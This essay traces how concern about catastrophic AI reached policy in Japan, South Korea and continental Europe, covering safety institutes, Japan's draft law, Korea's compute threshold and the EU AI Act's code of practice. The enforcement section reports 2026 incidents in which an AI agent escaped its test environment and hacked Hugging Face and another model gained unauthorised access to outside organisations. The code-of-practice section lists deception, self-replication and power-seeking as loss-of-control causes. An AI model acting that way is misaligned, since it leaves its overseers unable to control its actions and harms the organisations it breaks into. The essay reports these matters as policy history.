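Some Japanese researchers were thinking about very capable machines well before foreign groups took an interest in the country. Hiroshi Yamakawa chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that promotes human-like AI modelled on the structure of the brain. Like Huang Tiejun in Beijing, he had a professional reason to ask what such AI might do. Koichi Takahashi, a computational biologist who also belongs to the Initiative, wrote a 2018 paper on the paths machine intelligence might take.

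These beginnings did not produce a research field. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) found that long-term risks received relatively little attention and that Japan had only a minor presence in alignment research. Japan had debated AI governance actively for years, but mostly in terms of bias, privacy, copyright and false information.

Meetings devoted to AI safety began in Japan in 2018, according to Esa Koskinen's 2026 survey of the field there. They became more regular after AI Safety Tokyo was founded in January 2023. Koskinen now directs the group as a volunteer, and it holds a weekly seminar on the research literature. Its listed members and guests include software engineers, a technology lawyer and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

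In March 2023 Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Araya, a Tokyo company that works on neuroscience and AI, held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference. They planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 took part, of whom 27 were from Japan, 21 were from Western countries and 17 joined online. The Long-Term Future Fund paid the costs and some of the travel. The two-day programme had to serve both newcomers and specialists. It started with an introduction to alignment and went deeper in four stages.

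The event was more useful to the newcomers. In the organisers' survey, nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned more about alignment, and most described a sense of urgency. Western participants gave lower ratings, and one found the event no help at all. Some of the Japanese audience struggled with the technical language. RIKEN, a leading research institute, held its own event that weekend, which kept away several people who had wanted to come.

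The organisers called the conference a success but said they could not yet tell whether it would start a lasting conversation. Some early signs suggested it might. An online discussion group grew to nearly 150 members, a few participants began translating texts, and Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time. Araya's chief executive, Ryota Kanai, then co-founded the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), which Takahashi chairs. By June 2024 ALIGN had about 100 active members, held study groups, and was about to launch what it called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese.

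This is close to the sequence the carrier account predicts, in which foreign money and visitors arrive first and a local group forms afterwards. But Araya had agreed to co-host the conference before it could have persuaded anyone, and Takahashi and Yamakawa had been writing about advanced AI for years. The visitors probably sped up something that a few Japanese researchers already wanted.

In 2024 Takahashi gave ALIGN 18 months to make AI safety "a normal part of public discussion", research and policy in Japan. But in 2026 Koskinen reported that AI risks, especially existential ones, were still almost unheard of among politicians and the public. Koskinen thought many decision-makers were willing to learn but had too little to read in Japanese.

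### Living alongside superintelligence

Yamakawa and two colleagues, Yusuke Hayashi and Yoshinori Okamoto, have responded to the concern by proposing a field they call post-singularity symbiosis. It would study how people could adapt and survive in a world where a lasting superintelligence had the dominant influence, and how they could keep as much as possible of what they now value. They describe the work as preventive, meaning it should begin before such a system exists.

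In June 2025 Yamakawa published a short manifesto on the same theme, and in January 2026 ALIGN set up a chapter to develop it. In *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”*, Yamakawa (2026) argues that people's ability to control AI unilaterally, as a mere tool, is changing. In the manifesto, Yamakawa describes the "most promising route to a sustainable future" as one in which humans and AIs flourish together, protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophic risks. The chapter's council includes philosophers, neuroscientists and roboticists, and the chapter has invited research on "AI immune systems" and "emergent machine ethics".

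By Acharya's standard this is localisation, because Yamakawa keeps the danger but changes the remedy. Bostrom treats losing control of a superintelligence as the disaster to prevent, while Yamakawa treats it more as a condition that people should prepare to live with. Following Bostrom, one could object that a superintelligence might have no interest in protecting anyone's well-being, and that people who had already lost control would have little to bargain with. Symbiosis therefore seems to depend on solving much of the alignment problem first.

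ALIGN also pursues approaches other than symbiosis. Takahashi's plan for the network includes aligning today's models and controlling more capable future ones, and ALIGN's members have worked on mechanistic interpretability. Hayashi and Yamakawa have a mathematical project that asks whether, and under what conditions, a society of humans, ordinary AIs and superintelligences could settle into a stable state. The project could find that no such state is possible. But symbiosis gives developers and ministries little to do now, which may limit its influence on policy.

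People in the field often attribute this reframing to Japanese culture. They suggest that animist and Buddhist traditions make it natural to see a machine as a companion, and that cartoon robots such as Astro Boy are more often friends than rebels. One Japanese supporter of the symbiosis research said this background had shaped their research question. That is reasonable evidence about one person, but much weaker evidence about why a country of more than 120 million people has few alignment researchers. Nobody in these discussions offers a survey comparing what Japanese and Western engineers expect of advanced AI, or shows that religious belief predicts those expectations.

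The cultural explanations also contradict each other. Koskinen says that Japanese culture tends to value safety and caution, and expects this to help the cause. A lawyer active in the Tokyo group blamed the style of argument, saying that Japanese audiences respond to concrete risks in context, not to a small probability of a very specific disaster. Culture is a weak explanation if it can account for both indifference and a promising audience. The shortage of paid jobs and Japanese texts is easier to verify. The reaction of the 2023 audience suggests that the idea was not especially hard to accept, although these people had chosen to attend.

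### An institute that could not test models

Japan's government approached the subject through diplomacy, using its presidency of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, to launch the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. By December the G7 leaders had approved a framework with guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies that follow the voluntary code are expected to look for dangers that include catastrophic ones, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves. A wider "Friends Group" of supporters has since grown to 56 countries and regions.

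The government founded the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024, and official documents give two accounts of why. An English overview, J-AISI (2026), presents the institute as a successor to the Hiroshima Process. A Japanese policy paper, 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), starts with the Bletchley summit and the British and American institutes, then says that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered a Japanese one the following month. The Japanese account fits DiMaggio and Powell's idea of imitation fairly well. Both accounts may be true, since a government leading a diplomatic process on AI would want the new institution its partners had.

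J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety broadly, in terms of fairness, privacy, security, transparency and the reduction of physical, psychological and economic risks. A catastrophe would count as a physical risk, but the definition does not single it out or mention human control. The institute has mainly produced guides for companies on how to evaluate an AI system, attack one to find its faults, manage data and appoint a chief AI officer. It has also released a free evaluation tool, joined the international network's tests and signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic.

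In April 2026 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates Japanese AI policy, reported in its policy paper that Japan's AI Safety Institute could not build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. The institute had not examined models for deliberate malfunction, manipulation of users' opinions or hidden back doors. National laboratories had the relevant expertise, but the institute did not direct them and mostly used their results. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of people and money. The economy ministry (経済産業省) had given the same explanation three months earlier in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026).

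The institute's supplementary funding has since grown from ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 budget to ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in the next one. It had 31 staff in April 2026, some of whom also held other jobs. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, the size of the British institute, but the roadmap in the Cabinet Office paper reaches only 100 by fiscal 2028. Civil-service pay limits make recruitment difficult, so the Cabinet Office has asked ministries to lend the institute staff.

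The Cabinet Office planned to spend the institute's larger budget of ¥8.8 billion on checking Japanese-language outputs, guidelines for AI agents, the safety of robots that work beside people, and preparations for testing frontier models before release. Its roadmap lists evaluating whether AI helps with chemical and biological weapons on the same line as deepfakes and copyright infringement. In *AISIの活動紹介* (村上, 2026), the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, says its purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Iyer had predicted that a second wave of institutes would combine safety with innovation, but Japan's institute combined them even though it was only the third in the world.

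The new money does not reach the volunteers. Koskinen notes that the institute makes no grants, had published no evaluations of frontier models by mid-2026, and works with the volunteer groups mostly through joint events. People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 applications to other funders that year and received only small sums for venues. About a dozen of Koskinen's contacts had come to Japan from abroad, worked on AI safety for six months and then left the field for lack of funding. An annual conference that began in Tokyo moved to Oxford in 2026.

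Koskinen estimates that Japanese groups, not counting the institute, need another $2.1 million for 2027, enough to employ about 35 researchers and ten other staff. Koskinen has an interest in this estimate, as the head of one of the groups that would benefit. It also looks low for that many people. At Koskinen's figure of about $60,000 a year for a mid-career researcher, 45 full-time people would cost $2.7 million, so some would presumably be part-time, paid less or already partly funded. Even if the groups needed twice the estimate, that would be less than a tenth of the institute's ¥8.8 billion.

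### From promotion to penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, matched the institute's priorities. Under the Act, companies that use AI should cooperate with government policy, and the state can collect information and offer guidance and advice. The main provision on harm, Article 16, directs the state to analyse cases in which AI has already infringed people's rights or interests. Analysis after the fact may be adequate for a deepfake, but it would come too late for a catastrophe.

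The government's view of the risks changed in 2026, largely because of hacking. It revised its national AI plan after only six months, and Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the drafters had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The revised plan, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), still aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", but its governance chapter warns of autonomous cyberattacks, effects on employment, and large failures caused by chains of malfunctions. The plan directs the institute to evaluate frontier AI to deter threats to national security, and it promises a review of the Promotion Act.

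A working group began that review in October. Its founding paper cites growing concern that a highly capable AI could gravely endanger people's lives if someone misused it or it behaved unexpectedly. On 11 November officials showed the group a draft, described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The draft divides AI by capability and type of risk, and would apply binding rules only to systems above a certain level of performance that pose certain "specific risks". Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

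The group's members disagreed about how far to go. Some said voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 works only partly, and asked whether the state should be able to demand a report before harm occurs. Others warned that unclear rules would frighten companies, or that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese firms. The officials asked six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, about cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism.

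None of the seven members is listed as affiliated with ALIGN or AI Safety Tokyo. They are mostly lawyers and law professors, along with a computer scientist, a technology executive and a representative of big business. The volunteers may have had some indirect influence, but a foreign company's hacking model seems to have influenced Japanese policy more in a few months than their seminars had in three years.

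Japan remains careful about international commitments. At a French-hosted meeting on AI security that month, Takaichi called for closer cooperation but did not sign the final document, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*.

### South Korea's threshold

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, inside a state electronics research institute. The launch announcement listed loss of control among the risks to be studied, alongside misuse and technical limitations, which went further than Japan's definition of safety. But the first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, stressed that the institute would not regulate anyone and would help Korean companies compete abroad.

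The two institutes began comparing methods at their first joint technical workshop, held in October 2026 with 30 participants. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Korean side presented its policy research, model evaluations and test attacks on models that handle images or sound as well as text.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the Act took effect in January 2026. Most of it concerns industrial policy, labelling and "high-impact" uses such as medical care, but Article 32 applies to systems trained with more than a set amount of computation, which a later decree fixed at 10²⁶ operations.

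| | Japan: 2025 Act | Japan: November 2026 draft | South Korea: Article 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that use AI in their business | Providers of AI above a level still to be chosen | Companies whose systems passed 10²⁶ training operations |
| What they must do | Cooperate with government policy | Take safety measures against "specific risks" and report to the state | Identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents and report the results |
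| Sanction | None | Penalties for defying an order | A fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for defying an order |

Article 32 does not mention catastrophe, and a company could try to satisfy it by managing ordinary errors. But its computation threshold suggests that legislators were worried about what the most capable systems might be able to do. A small hiring program can discriminate as easily as a huge one, so legislators who cared only about bias or privacy would have little reason to single out the models trained with the most computation.

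The origin of the threshold is harder to establish. The institute is very unlikely to have been the source, since it was only a month old when the Act passed, though it could have advised on the decree. Ministers at the Seoul summit had promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, so Korean officials knew the idea well. The number probably came from the United States, where President Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10²⁶, as does California's law. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵. The similarity is good evidence of borrowing but little evidence of motive. Korean legislators may have shared the fear behind the American figure, or they may have wanted a respectable rule set high enough to spare their own companies. The best evidence of their motive would be the bill in which the clause first appeared and the committee's debates on it.

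The small fine and the high threshold both support the less flattering interpretation. A $20,000 penalty would not worry a company that can afford to train a model above the threshold. A fixed amount of computation also becomes a less reliable guide to capability as developers learn to train capable models with less computation, which is why a member of Japan's working group argued for measuring capabilities as well. Still, Article 32 gives Korean officials a legal reason to ask a frontier developer about its risk management, which Japanese officials do not yet have.

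Neither country's institute seems to have brought concern about catastrophic AI into law. The Japanese institute spent its first two years writing guides, and the demand for binding rules came after the capabilities of foreign models had become clear. Haas's point that experts may move an institution away from its founders' motives assumes experts with time and independence, but Japan had staffed its institute partly with people on loan from companies and ministries. The institute did give politicians an existing place to send money when they became worried. Its role under a new law is one of the questions before the working group.

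The group also has to decide which "specific risks" will count. If the list covers only cyberattacks and terrorist weapons, the law will cover misuse but not a model that escapes its operators' control, even though the group's founding paper named unexpected behaviour by AI as one of two dangers.

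## Continental Europe: from advocacy groups to binding law

The European Union can fine the developer of a very large AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and make it withdraw the model, while South Korea can fine a developer about $20,000 for defying an order about such a model. But the first draft of the EU's AI Act, written by the European Commission, the EU's executive, in April 2021, included no rules for general-purpose models. The official who led the drafting now doubts that the EU should have regulated the technology at all.

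### A draft about uses

The Commission based its draft AI Act on product safety law. A manufacturer who wants to sell lifts or toys in the EU must first show that they meet the rules for that kind of product, and *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes how the draft adapted this procedure to AI. The requirements depended on what a system was for, so software that screened job applicants would face strict ones, while a spam filter would face almost none.

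Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher on the Commission's expert group, had instead proposed red lines for AGI and for AI that people could no longer understand or control. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, says in *Byte by byte* (2023) that the other members did not take him seriously. Metzinger had already co-written a discussion paper on AI's risks with members of the Swiss effective altruism movement in 2015. The concern thus reached Brussels early, through a European professor who knew the movement, but it made no progress there.

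A more practical objection was more successful. A general-purpose model can write advertisements, sort job applications and explain chemistry, so it has no single use for a regulator to classify. Under the draft, the duties would have fallen on companies that built products with the model, even if only the model's developer could find or correct a fault. The Future of Life Institute and others warned the Commission about this gap in August 2021, Risto Uuk writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). Uuk's account is a participant's, since he leads the institute's European policy work and helped to shape the final rules. The objection didn't depend on any view about extinction, and governments took it up within months.

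| Date | Who acted | Position on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission | No rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council of member states | Such AI might need its own treatment |
| 2022 | France, as the next chair | Treat it separately from other AI systems |
| December 2022 | Council | Some duties for providers, with the details left to the Commission |
| June 2023 | European Parliament | Duties for the developers of all "foundation models" |
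| October 2023 | Negotiators | A top tier for "very capable" models |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | A code of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for all, and more for models with "systemic risk" |

Large American companies resisted from the start. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes a "fierce" campaign against regulating general-purpose AI. Shortly before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI was telling EU officials to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology.

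### ChatGPT and the open letters

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's principal drafter, later told a Swiss newspaper that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which reports the interview, is hostile to the law. In Mazzini's account, lawmakers added a new section to a nearly finished text because their terms would end in spring 2024 and they wanted to show voters a result. On that account, they acted partly for political advantage, though with voters at home.

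In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute then published its letter calling for a six-month pause. Mazzini (2025) places the letter next to ChatGPT in a timeline of the negotiations. The members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading work on the Act responded with a joint statement calling for a global AI summit. In *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?*, the German think tank SNV announced a discussion with Max Tegmark about how Europe might turn a pause into policy. When Parliament debated the Act on 13 June, several speakers mentioned the open letters and existential risk. That September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen raised the danger of extinction in her annual speech.

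The people writing the law were less impressed. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered it through Parliament, said in July that "reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios" (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*). Parliament's text reflected that view. It required developers of foundation models to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, but did not list escape from human control.

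Safety groups had far less access to EU policymakers than companies did. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to mid-October, and 185 of them were with companies or trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Those 12 were the total for consumer, privacy and human rights groups as well as groups worried about extinction. If the anglophone network influenced the Act, it did so through a few well-placed arguments and extensive publicity.

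### Three governments change sides

In October 2023 the negotiators discussed a top tier for models whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Independent auditors would have vetted these models regularly. The Future Society, a think tank that had pressed for rules on advanced models, estimated that about ten providers would qualify.

Microsoft also asked the negotiators to focus on the most capable models, because this would exempt all the others. Google wanted them to reject a separate tier for those models. A company could support a narrow top tier to limit the law's reach, so its support is poor evidence that it feared a catastrophe.

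The most serious resistance came from European governments. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises. They argued, as OpenAI and Microsoft had, that the risks lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology. Under their proposal, developers would publish information sheets about their models, follow a code of conduct, and face penalties only after repeated breaches.

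The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Germany had hopes for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a founding adviser to Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organise a protest letter from 150 European companies.

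The Future of Life Institute (2023) replied within three days. It compared the proposals then circulating and found that the joint paper had the fewest provisions on foundation models, even fewer than President Biden's recent order. A week later, a group of AI experts told the German government that leaving these models out would be a historic failure. Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of one meeting over the issue. The Commission then offered a tiered compromise with weaker duties, and the final deal in December took the same approach. The start-ups had come close to removing the section on foundation models, and probably did more to weaken it than the American companies had in two years.

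### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need only do the last two. If a model carries systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, test it with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against intruders, even if it is released under an open licence.

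"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary English. The risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the South Korean figure. This lets regulators identify such models quickly without first proving that a particular one is dangerous.

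The Act mentions loss of control in recital 110, not in the articles that impose these duties. Recitals are part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and to models that copy themselves or train other models. The quoted words also appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed about five weeks before the negotiators reached their deal. This shared wording is the clearest trace of the anglophone network in the Act. Britain had brought the phrase into diplomatic use, and European lawmakers could cite it as an agreed international view without defending a theory about superintelligence.

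### The code that filled in the details

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 after nearly a thousand stakeholders had taken part. The code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it is meeting its legal duties. A company that doesn't sign has to show this another way.

The safety chapter requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists are recognisably Bostrom's worries, and include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed.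 But the definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent, so it could also cover an agent that nobody can stop for a few hours, if the effects were large enough to count as systemic.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer should handle each risk. The developer first writes a framework that defines tiers of danger and the safeguards each tier would need. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. For each model, it works out how the harm could come about, runs tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It has to complete this process before releasing the model and describe it in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

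Developers still choose their own tiers, as they did under the Seoul pledge, but they now have to justify their choices to an authority that can punish them. The chapter's glossary also lists AI models as possible "insider threats", along with industrial spies and disgruntled employees, because a model might copy itself out of secure storage.

Parts of the chapter are distinctively European. It applies the precautionary principle, long familiar from EU environmental law, to risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Developers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones. They must consider discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democratic processes, for example, but only the four named risks must be treated as systemic in every case. This order of priorities differed from Parliament's, which had started with fundamental rights and democracy.

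The choice of drafters helps to explain this. The Commission appointed nine independent experts to lead the work on the chapter. At least four had close ties to the anglophone network:

- Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the three working groups.
- Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI.
- Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped to set up Britain's safety institute.
- Daniel Privitera, the founder of a Berlin think tank and a lead writer of Bengio's scientific report.

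Matthias Samwald, a researcher in Vienna, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, chaired the other two working groups. Neither came from the network. Companies and civil society commented on every draft, so people from the network could not dictate the result. But they had thought about loss of control for years, and few other participants would have had a definition of it ready.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. No major Chinese developer is on the list. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed, less than two years after their governments tried to keep such rules out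 of the law.

Most of these signatures are little evidence of concern about catastrophe. The drafters assumed that only five to 15 providers would have to follow the safety chapter, so a small company can accept it without taking on any real burden. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that larger companies had a practical reason to sign, because they expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

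### The first months of enforcement

For a year the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order safeguards and restrict access to the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

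The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September a Commission spokesman told developers to get their advanced models under control and said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

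Those incidents had happened over the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and asked for more, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Benifei, who had dismissed apocalyptic scenarios in 2023, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

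*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, but agents can escape during testing, before anyone in Europe can buy the model. Companies that sign the code agree to manage risk during development too, but signing is voluntary. If the lawyers who read the Act narrowly are right, it is weakest during development, when loss of control may first appear.

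Lawmakers have delayed much of the original Act. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that a package of amendments, the AI omnibus, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

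So the section that lawmakers added last is in force before the high-risk rules at the core of the Commission's original proposal. The pressure to delay those rules came mainly from people worried about European competitiveness. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had called for suspending them until the EU better understood their drawbacks. The timing also fits the idea that concern about catastrophe displaced concern about nearer harms, but nobody has shown that the AI Office's work on frontier models took money or staff from the high-risk rules.

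The AI Office has too few staff for its work on frontier AI. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit. The code's drafters wanted 100 in that unit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the shortage to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all member states. The unit had no head for about 18 months, until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had worked on digital policy for two decades (Bertuzzi 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

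Members of the anglophone network have been more willing than most to take these jobs. 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office* recommends the office to readers who want to help AGI go well. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the safety unit have links to effective altruism, and describes a contest between their priorities and those of people who approach AI through human rights. "Links" can mean anything from a former job to a weekend conference, and the officials answer to a hierarchy that doesn't share the movement's views.

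Outside advisers come from similar circles. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once helped run Bostrom's institute in Oxford, chairs the Act's 60-member Scientific Panel (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A researcher from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, is also a member (CAIS, 2026). The AI Office chose FAR.AI, which helped organise the dialogues with Chinese scientists, to lead research on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Haas's argument about experts applies better here than it did in Japan, because a vague legal phrase leaves specialists a lot to decide.

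### The groups outside Brussels

The continent's oldest organised group began in Basel, Switzerland, in the early 2010s, when activists set up what became the Effective Altruism Foundation. It grew out of the Swiss branch of a German humanist organisation. The activists had a distinct focus on preventing extreme suffering, which they applied to advanced AI. Their research group later moved to London and became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The effort started locally, but its most committed people ended up in the English-speaking network.

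In 2021, two former organisers of the effective altruism group in Geneva founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance to work with diplomats at the United Nations. They had adopted their long-term outlook from abroad, but chose this work because they were in Geneva, where a small group can meet officials from most of the world's governments without travelling.

In France, students at the *écoles normales supérieures*, elite colleges that train many of the country's scientists, started EffiSciences to steer research towards urgent problems. Its members taught AI safety at university and developed ML4Good, an intensive course of about ten days that organisers later repeated in other countries. In 2024 people from this group founded the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA). The centre does research and advises policymakers, and it helped organise the 2025 call for AI red lines.

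The Dutch groups tried to reach the public. Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in 2021 to get extinction risks into newspapers and debates. Its researchers also tested whether reading or watching such coverage changed people's minds. Joep Meindertsma, who ran a software company, became worried after reading *Superintelligence* and started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. This is one of the few cases where a book led fairly directly to an organisation. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office and now has groups in several countries, including the United States.

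Some Dutch academics were moving in the same direction. Wim Nuijten, who directed the AI institute at Eindhoven University of Technology, signed the pause letter. *AI has the potential to save humanity*, an article in the university's newspaper, Cursor, quotes him as saying that AGI might arrive in under twenty years, down from an earlier estimate of forty or fifty. The forecast had changed because of rapid progress in AI, though it was a foreign letter that gave him an occasion to speak. He recommended work on alignment and on the AI Act.

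Prague has the strongest research group with a local base. Jan Kulveit, a physicist who had worked at the Oxford institute, returned to lead the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University. The Czech movement had been running an international summer school on alignment since 2018. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues published a paper on "gradual disempowerment", which argues that people could lose control of society without an AI takeover, because companies and states would slowly stop needing them. The paper changed the argument that Czech researchers had imported, and researchers in Britain and America took up the new version.

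All these groups depended on ideas from the anglophone network, but most of their founders were local people acting on their own initiative. The Future of Life Institute's work in Brussels is closer to an imported programme, since an American organisation set the goal and paid for it, although it hired Europeans to do the work. This effort also played a much larger part in shaping the Act. PauseAI began only a month before Parliament voted, and CeSIA was founded after the deal. The national groups show how far the concern had spread, but most of them formed too late to have put it into the law.

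### France: the risk becomes a matter of evaluation and industry

France supported separate rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, then tried to remove most of them in 2023. Mistral's arrival explains much of the change. A government has more reason to worry about the burden of regulation when it falls on a promising domestic developer and not only on foreign ones. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, sat on a new French committee on AI with Cédric O and representatives of Google and Meta, which gave the company a direct way to make its case.

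France also has unusually prominent sceptics. Yann LeCun, the French-born Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea that AI would threaten humanity and argued that the language models of the time were far from human intelligence. Mensch has compared belief in AGI to belief in God. Both had commercial reasons to oppose strict rules, but LeCun's technical argument deserves an answer on its merits. It has become a weak argument against regulating present systems, because the agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did not need human-level intelligence to exceed the limits their operators set.

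At the end of January 2025, days before it hosted the Paris summit, the French government announced INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. INESIA is a partnership of four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it jointly.

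That arrangement shows how the government reshaped the concern. The French word *sécurité* can mean safety or security, much like the Chinese *anquan*, and INESIA's supervisors represent national security and industry. A testing laboratory can measure a model's reliability, and the cybersecurity agency can try to break into it. Both skills would help with a study of loss of control, but the government did not ask for one in the launch announcement. By Acharya's standard, INESIA kept the form of the idea without its core, at least at first.

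French companies are nevertheless subject to the EU's rules, and Mistral has signed a code that lists loss of control as a risk. The French government's doubts therefore matter less than they would in Japan. When the government won't listen, CeSIA can take its arguments to the EU's AI Office, an option that volunteers in Tokyo do not have.

### Would the law have widened anyway?

One account, which flatters the anglophone network, is that a few dozen people turned a fringe worry into binding law. In this account, the Future of Life Institute spotted the gap in 2021, helped create the urgency of 2023 with its letter, and defended the rules when three large countries opposed them. Corporate Europe Observatory argues instead that talk of existential risk gave big technology companies access to politicians and distracted attention from the harm AI was already doing.

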